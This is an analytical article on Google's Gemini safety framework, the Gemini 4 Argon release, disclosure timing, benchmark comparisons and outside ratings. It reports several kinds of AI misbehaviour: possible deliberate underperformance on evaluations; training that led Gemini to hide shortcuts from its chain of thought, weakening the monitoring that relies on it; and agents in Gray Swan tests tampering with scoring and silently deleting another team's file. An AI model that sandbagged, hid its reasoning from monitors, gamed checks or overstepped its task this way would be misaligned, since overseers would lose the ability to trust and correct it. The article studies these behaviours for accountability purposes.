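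The reviewers also saw only weak evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the tested abilities in real use, which Google needed to show, though they saw moderate evidence that it did poorly on these particular tasks. Google had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. It also had not defined "internal deployment", which could mean anything from use by a few research teams to use across a company of about 185,000 people.

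It is unclear whether Google used this safety case to decide on a release. Barrett and colleagues judged it by the standards of industries such as aviation and had little contact with Google, so they may have demanded too much of a research exercise. But they also warned that developers want agents that understand their own situation, and so are working to build some of the abilities whose absence was supposed to make the model safe. That warning holds either way. The reviewers wanted the safety case to state which results would invalidate it.

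### Gemini 4 Argon

Six months later, Gemini 4 Argon passed 14 of 15 tests of stealth and situational awareness. Gemini 3 Pro had passed 4 of 15 less than a year earlier. Google could no longer rule out that Argon had reached the stealth TCL, though this doesn't mean the model is misaligned. Because Google can't use a lack of capability as its main reassurance, the framework now requires it to rely on safeguards or on evidence that the model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies.

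Google also could not rule out that Argon had reached the CCLs for biological weapons and cyber attacks. Argon solved all 12 simulated end-to-end cyber attacks, and the previous generation solved 5. Gemini 3 Pro solved none in a set of 13, so its result isn't directly comparable with the other two. "Cannot rule out" is a formal category for Google, which leaves a safety margin for gaps in its tests and adds safeguards when the evidence can't exclude a CCL.

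At that point Google has to justify release by its safeguards, because the model may well have the dangerous ability. A safety case for misuse needs evidence that the safeguards recognise dangerous requests and still work when people try to get around them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes evaluations of both for cyber and CBRN, and independent testing in all three misuse areas. Google can also cite the scale of a release in support of it, because a small private release carries less risk than a public one.

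Cyber defenders got Argon before its general release, as Riley (2026) reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*. The scale of this first release mattered because the framework treats small releases to trusted testers more leniently, and even lets Google skip the full capability assessment if its governance body accepts the risk. Early access also gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can use the same model, though they had only 13 days with Argon. The US government also carried out a voluntary review. On the day of the general release, Dragan and Popa (2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

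Google found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. This does not meet the automation CCL, which requires a model to do a whole team's work.

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon four weeks after Argon, and Kavukcuoglu called Carbon the company's strongest model, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" capabilities. That description makes Carbon a clear candidate for a new assessment, even if Google counts it as an update of Argon rather than a new model. Argon may already be at the cyber CCL, and a safety case based on one model's abilities may not hold for a stronger one.

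### Penalising the chain of thought

Google also disclosed an accident in training that is relevant to how well it can monitor its models. Google can read Gemini's chain of thought for signs of bad behaviour, but this works only if the text reflects what the model is doing. In November 2025 Google said that it penalised Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning for excessive length but, with minor exceptions, ignored its content when calculating other rewards. It wanted to avoid teaching the model to write reasoning that looked safe but was misleading.

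Gemini models sometimes try to cheat on their training tasks by taking shortcuts. When training accidentally penalised the chain of thought, shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it, and the training rewards both equally.

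Anyone who looked only at the 61 percent would have thought the training had worked. The accident matters more after Argon's test results because Google names chain-of-thought monitoring as one safeguard it could add for models at the stealth TCL. If a model learns to leave its misbehaviour out of its reasoning, that safeguard weakens just as Google starts to rely on it. Google has to compare the model's reasoning with its actions to detect the problem.

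### Who decides what is acceptable

The framework's wording gives Google a good deal of freedom. When Google estimates the remaining risk of misuse, it may take into account that a competitor has already released a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards. Google reasons that its own model would then add little risk, because an attacker would use the less protected one. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every company follows it, the least careful one determines how careful the rest need to be, and companies can cite each new release to justify their own. The competitor might also improve its safeguards later, leaving Google's model as the easier target.

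Google applies similar reasoning to security. It may accept less than the recommended level if its protection matches what others give comparable models. It argues that strict measures do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them. This is partly true of theft, because a thief needs only one poorly guarded model, but any company can use the same argument to justify waiting for the others.

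Google requires safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model outside the company. It says background checks and access restrictions are enough to deal with misuse by its own staff. Protection against theft still applies to internal models. The rules for AI research and misalignment are stricter and cover "high-risk" internal uses, such as automating AI research or building security systems, though Google decides which uses count as high-risk. Treating these risks differently from misuse is sensible, because a misaligned model could do damage without ever being released to the public.

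Google also decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework identifies the decision-maker only as "the appropriate governance function", but for Deep Think, Google said that its Responsibility and Safety Council, which is part of Google DeepMind, made the release decisions. Google defends the use of judgment by arguing that the science of AI risk is young, assessments will often be partly subjective, and safeguards should be in proportion to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". These are good reasons not to rely on a mechanical rule, but they don't explain why the company that wants to sell the model should make the final judgment alone. The framework gives no outsider the power to stop a release, and if a model at a CCL poses a material risk to public safety that Google hasn't dealt with, Google says only that it "aims" to share relevant information with governments.

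## What Google publishes about Gemini and how to check it

Google itself decides whether to release a Gemini model, so outsiders have to rely on its documents and what they can measure themselves. A major release comes with up to four kinds of document.

Google publishes a launch post on the day it announces a model. The post is marketing, with a selection of favourable test scores and details of who can use the model. The model card follows a fixed outline. The technical report, which Google compares to an academic paper, comes later. The Gemini 2.5 report is dated June 17, 2025, twelve weeks after the public first got 2.5 Pro.

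A Framework report covers the severe risks. For each risk area, Google explains how it thinks a model could cause harm, which tests it ran and whether the model reached a CCL. In spring 2025 Google included these results in a section of the model card, and that November it published a separate document for Gemini 3 Pro. The equivalent for Gemini 4 Argon, the *Safety & Security Report*, is more than 90 pages long and also covers safeguards.

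Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists each card with the date of its latest update, so finding out when a card first appeared requires an archived copy. Gemini 2.5 Pro's entry, for example, shows June 27, 2025, rather than the much-disputed date when its card first appeared.

### Was the safety report there at release?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card, and within days opened it to free users of the Gemini app. TechCrunch asked about the missing card in *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). Tulsee Doshi, who leads the Gemini product team, said that the release was experimental and that Google wanted feedback before finishing the model. She said Google had already tested it for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available.

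The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out on April 16, 22 days after the model's release. It had no results on dangerous capabilities, though Google said a report on them was "coming soon". The version updated on May 9 includes the results. The public could therefore use 2.5 Pro for weeks before learning that it had crossed the alert threshold for cyber attacks.

Google had made two promises about reporting. In July 2023 it was one of seven companies that agreed with the White House to publish a report, including safety evaluations, for every significant new public release. That promise covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier, but Google said when it launched 2.5 Pro that the model led a public ranking by a wide margin, which suggests the promise applied. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Google and other companies promised to be open about how they assess severe risks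 and to explain what part outsiders play. The Seoul commitments set no deadline and let companies withhold sensitive commercial information, so a breach is harder to prove.

Google's defence has some merit, since an experimental model can change quickly and Google did replace the March version in May. But a model's risk depends on what it can do and who can use it, and neither promise excluded experimental models. The defence also didn't apply to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had been generally available since February and, TechCrunch reported, had no model card either.

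In an August 2025 open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed schedule and to name its outside testers. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5.

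Google's timing has since improved. The cards for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro are dated the day each model came out, even though Google called 3.1 Pro a preview. Argon's card and the safety post by Dragan and Popa are dated October 13, the day of general release, but selected security companies had been using the model since September 30. Security companies also got Carbon nearly two weeks early, and Franzen (2026), in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*, reported that they can use a specialised version with fewer guardrails. Safety results for the public model don't automatically apply to that version.

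California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report before or when they deploy a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators, and a violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. The act defines deploying as making the model available to others, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Calling a model experimental would therefore give Google little protection if millions of people could use it. Early access for security companies is harder to classify, because they test the model but also use it for their work.

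The European Union's AI Act also imposes duties on developers of the most capable models, and Google has signed the code of practice that spells them out. Under the code, Google gives a safety report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The public is entitled only to a summary, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules. An outsider can check whether Google met California's deadline by comparing two dates, but has to trust the AI Office to check most other requirements.

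### Are the comparisons like for like?

When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it advertised a score of 90.0 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. The estimated score for human experts was 89.8 percent. Google's chart compared Gemini Ultra's score with 86.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4, which was tested under different conditions.

GPT-4 saw five sample questions with answers and then answered each exam question once. Gemini Ultra wrote out its reasoning and answered each question 32 times. If enough of the 32 answers agreed, the most common one counted. If not, Google's software ignored them and took the answer that the model gave without any reasoning. Google chose the required level of agreement using a separate set of questions. Its technical report gives both models' scores under both methods:

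| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 answers with the agreement rule | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Gemini Ultra was 2.7 points behind under one method and 2.7 points ahead under the other. Most of its gain came from the agreement rule, since a plain majority vote among the 32 answers gave Ultra only 85.0 percent. Google said the method let Gemini think more carefully about hard questions, and it labelled both methods on the chart. Google was right that reasoning first helps, and later Gemini models do this by default. But few people who used Gemini Ultra would have asked it each question 32 times, and Google should have used one method for both models in the chart.

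A promotional video from the same launch misled people more. It appeared to show Gemini chatting aloud with a man while watching him draw and make hand gestures. Google confirmed to Bloomberg that the conversation had not happened live and that staff had given the model still frames and written prompts. In one scene Gemini seems to recognise rock, paper, scissors from the gestures alone, but Google's blog post showed that the real prompt contained pictures of all three gestures and a hint that it was a game. Google did disclose in the video's description that it had shortened replies and reduced delays. Vinyals, then a co-lead of Gemini, said that the prompts and outputs were real and that the video showed what such products "could look like".

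Public rankings can mislead too. On LMArena, now called Arena, people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) showed that some companies could test many private variants there and publish only the best one's score. The paper counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google in early 2025. Suppose a company enters ten equally good variants, and luck typically moves each score about 10 points up or down. The highest of the ten scores will, on average, be about 15 points too high.

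Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google had received 19.2 percent of all the site's data, while 83 models with freely downloadable parameters had received 29.7 percent between them. More data helps a company tune its models to voters' tastes. LMArena replied that any developer may submit as many variants as it likes, that it had published this policy in 2024 and that new votes after a release correct a lucky score. It is right about luck, but new votes won't remove an advantage that comes from tuning. LMArena also disputed the paper's simulations and some of its figures. Armand Joulin, a Google DeepMind researcher, said Google had sent only one version of Gemma 3, its open model, for testing before release. Several of the researchers behind the paper worked at Cohere, which competes with Google.

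Similar problems appear in the notes of ordinary model cards. In the May 2025 card for 2.5 Pro, Google took its competitors' scores from their announcements. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, Google let Gemini make several attempts and choose among them, while the other companies used their own set-ups. Google reported that Gemini still scored lower than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 63.2 percent against 70.3 percent.

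The version of a model also matters, since different versions can share a name. The March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.7 percent on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. The May version was better at writing code but scored 83.0 percent on AIME, and the score in the June technical report was 88.0 percent.

### Has anyone outside repeated the result?

A company has less control over the test conditions when somebody else runs the test. Artificial Analysis, a company that measures AI models, combines several tests into an Intelligence Index. It also measures a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, out of all the factual questions it fails to answer correctly.

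Artificial Analysis (2026) changed both measures in late October 2026. It replaced several tests in the index, so that 60 percent of the index is now based on private questions or withheld answers, and it revised the factual questions. The words in brackets are the reasoning settings, of which "High" was Argon's highest.

| Model | Index, September 30 | Index, late October | Hallucination rate, September 30 | Hallucination rate, late October |
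|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 53 | 50 | 15% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | – | 59 | – | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 53 | 57 | 51% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | – | 58 | – | 50% |

Argon tied with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the old index and fell seven points behind it on the new one. Models can do well on public tests partly because their training data included similar questions. That might explain some of the gap, but Artificial Analysis also changed the mix of skills it tests. Argon's fall from 15 to 4 percent is probably due more to the new questions than to any change in the model. Because the tests change, these figures can be misleading when quoted without their dates.

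Carbon took first place on October 28, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that by November 17 Carbon, with 60 points at its top setting, had fallen behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

The low hallucination rates are a strength, but they don't mean that Gemini answers more questions correctly. Carbon answered 58 percent of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11 percent of the rest, which is under five wrong answers per hundred questions. Argon gave only about two wrong answers per hundred, but it answered just 48 percent correctly. On the older questions, GPT-6 Astra got 63 percent right and Argon 50 percent. A doctor or lawyer might prefer a model that declines to answer rather than guess, while someone who can easily check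 the answers might prefer one that gets more right.

Outside tests also help in judging Bloomberg's report that Argon had disappointed some Google employees, which Google denied. Doshi told Mills that many employees relied on Argon for "their hardest coding and research problems". On Terminal-Bench 4, in which a model works through a computer's command line, Artificial Analysis measured 57 percent for Argon and 4 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but two Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Argon. Employees could have been disappointed with Argon compared with its competitors even if Google was right about how much it had improved.

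Outsiders can test for cheating as well as accuracy. As part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios to test how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Agents cheated in 8.0 percent of runs with Gemini 4 Neon, the cheaper model that Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced on November 18 in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. With the older and smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash, they cheated in 62.8 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent, and the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

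Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing an obvious boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion. The scenarios are designed to elicit cheating, so the rates would probably be lower in everyday use. The gap between the two Gemini models is still too large to dismiss, so Neon's result isn't a reliable guide to how a Flash model behaves, or the reverse. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents other researchers from repeating the test.

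### What is left out?

Google has published the sizes of only a few small Gemini models, such as the two original Nano versions for phones (1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters) and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B (8 billion). Its main competitors don't publish the sizes of their flagship models either. Without this information, outsiders can't tell which of the smaller Gemini models fall under California's act, which applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations.

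Training data gets little more space. The May 2025 card for 2.5 Pro describes it in one paragraph of general categories. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) promises more essential information than earlier cards, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the 3.6 Flash card for data processing, hardware and software. The EU now requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. For data collected from the web, the summary must list the largest 10 percent of the domains used. That list would show whether a newspaper's site was a major source, but not which articles Google used.

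In May 2025 Google also replaced the raw chain of thought with summaries in AI Studio, its site for developers, and in the Gemini app. Some developers complained that they could no longer find where the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Google answered that summaries were tidier for consumers and a first step towards giving developers access to the reasoning through its programming interface, which had previously offered none. The change also benefits Google commercially, though Google didn't say so, because competitors can use raw reasoning to train their own models. Losing the raw reasoning matters for safety too, because outsiders can't compare Gemini's reasoning with its actions when they see only a summary written by another program. Google used that comparison to find that accidental training on the chain of thought made Gemini hide its shortcuts.

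Outside testers are often anonymous. In its Framework report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google attributes outside findings on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks only to "third party evaluator(s)". The model's launch post named the UK's AI Security Institute and the companies Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode, but readers can't match these names to the findings. It is therefore hard to ask a tester how much access or time it had, or whether it agrees with Google's account.

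The testers of Gemini 3 Pro also worked with an earlier version. Google said its own tests found no material change in capability between that version and the final one. Careful testing takes weeks, so some delay is unavoidable, but outsiders have to trust Google that the change was small. Google did name Panoplia Laboratories as the source of a laboratory trial, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, of whether AI helps novices with biological work.

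### How outside graders rate Google

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the uncontrolled development of powerful AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. A panel of independent experts grades companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI far more capable than today's), governance and accountability, and information sharing. These were the overall marks in December 2025, on the American scale where an A is worth 4 points:

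| Company | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | D | 1.17 |
| Z.ai | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | D | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.98 |

Google had risen from a C- that summer. No company got higher than a D for existential safety. Google told Reuters that it would keep improving safety and governance as its models became more capable.

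SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management, was harsher in July 2025, giving Google DeepMind 20 percent, behind Anthropic (35), OpenAI (33) and Meta (22) and just ahead of xAI (18). The two organisations disagree about whether Google is better than Meta, which suggests that the middle rankings depend heavily on the choice of criteria. Both place Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Google, and neither rates any company highly.

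Both sets of marks are based far more on a company's policies and disclosures than on how any one model behaves, so they don't help much in choosing between Neon and 3.8 Flash. They also predate Gemini 4. The long report on Argon should raise Google's marks for information sharing, though its results will make graders examine the safeguards more closely.
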